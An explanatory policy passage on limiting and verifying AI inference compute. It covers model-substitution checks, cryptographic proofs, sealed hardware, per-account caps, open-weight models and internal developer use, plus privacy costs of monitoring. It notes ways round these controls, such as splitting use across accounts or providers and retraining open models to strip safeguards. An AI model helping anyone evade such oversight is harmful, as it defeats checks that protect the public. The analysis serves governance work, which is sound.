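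The checker needs a trusted copy of the weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that customers of a closed model can only compare its answers with earlier ones. This can reveal a change but not which model is running. The survey also describes a method for checking the charges for hidden reasoning tokens. The method detected up to 94.7% of false claims, but it needs the provider's cooperation.

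Cryptographic proofs could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights, but they take far too much compute for routine use. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the overhead at 1,000 to 10,000 times the original computation, so if an answer cost one cent to compute, its proof would cost $10 to $100. One system covered by *From Models to Services* can produce a proof in under 15 minutes, but only for models with up to 13 billion weights.

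Sealed hardware that certifies the software it runs is closer to use, and Ansari expects integration to take two to three years. Two of the four providers already sign some reasoning or tool calls cryptographically. The provider can use these signatures to detect tampering, but outsiders can't use them to verify which model ran.

All of these methods check answers that a provider discloses, so they cannot show that the provider made no other runs. Comparing reported tokens with a data centre's electricity use might expose large undeclared runs. But energy monitoring for individual requests is the only mechanism Ansari rates as speculative, because no provider offers it.

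### Where the limits do not reach

A cap on each account does not limit the total compute someone can use across several accounts or providers. Identity checks help within one company, but no company can see what a customer does with other providers. Banks face a similar problem when people split payments. Ansari credits the anti-money-laundering system's survival to international coordination, built over thirty years across more than 200 jurisdictions. AI providers have no comparable system for sharing information about suspicious use.

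Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no provider to count tokens or refuse a request. They can also retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards. A developer can therefore apply most of these controls only before publishing the weights. After that, the remaining limits are the cost of compute and any controls on the chips themselves. This gap in oversight grows as open models improve.

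When a developer uses its own models internally, it sets its own limits and keeps its own records. Ansari found that most of the mechanisms did not apply to developers, because they act where a service reaches its users. Sources also disagree about whether EU law covers internal use. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* says that models above the EU's training threshold require oversight only once they are on the EU market. Ansari cites legal research by Pistillo, which concludes that the EU AI Act also covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how to apply those duties to inference.

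Internal caps would still be useful if someone outside the project team had to approve large runs and an auditor could inspect the records. The company might resist this for research because it often cannot predict how much compute a problem will take. It could instead set a budget for the whole project and review that budget when the work changed direction.

### Privacy

A token count reveals little about what a customer is doing, which protects privacy but makes it impossible to distinguish a mathematician working on a proof from an attacker looking for security flaws by token count alone. Approving a larger budget therefore requires some information about the work. Ansari compares government monitoring of individual requests to communications surveillance, and considers it unresolved whether existing privacy laws would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement.

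Providers already keep some of this information. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days to detect abuse, though it lets approved customers opt out. For certain advanced models, including Claude Mythos, Google keeps prompts and responses for 60 days. Using these records for a provider's own safety reviews would be less intrusive than giving a government routine access to them.

Sealed hardware might eventually check a request without showing its contents to the provider's staff. Until then, the least intrusive arrangement would be to count everyone's tokens, verify the identity of customers who want large budgets, and examine the contents of only very large or suspicious runs. This would leave most people's conversations unread, but companies and researchers with confidential projects would face more scrutiny.

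Detecting work split across providers poses a greater risk to privacy. Companies would have to pool records of who uses AI and how much, which could expose business plans or help a government track its critics. Limiting the shared records to customers with exceptionally large budgets would reduce that risk, but would miss anyone who kept each account's use small.
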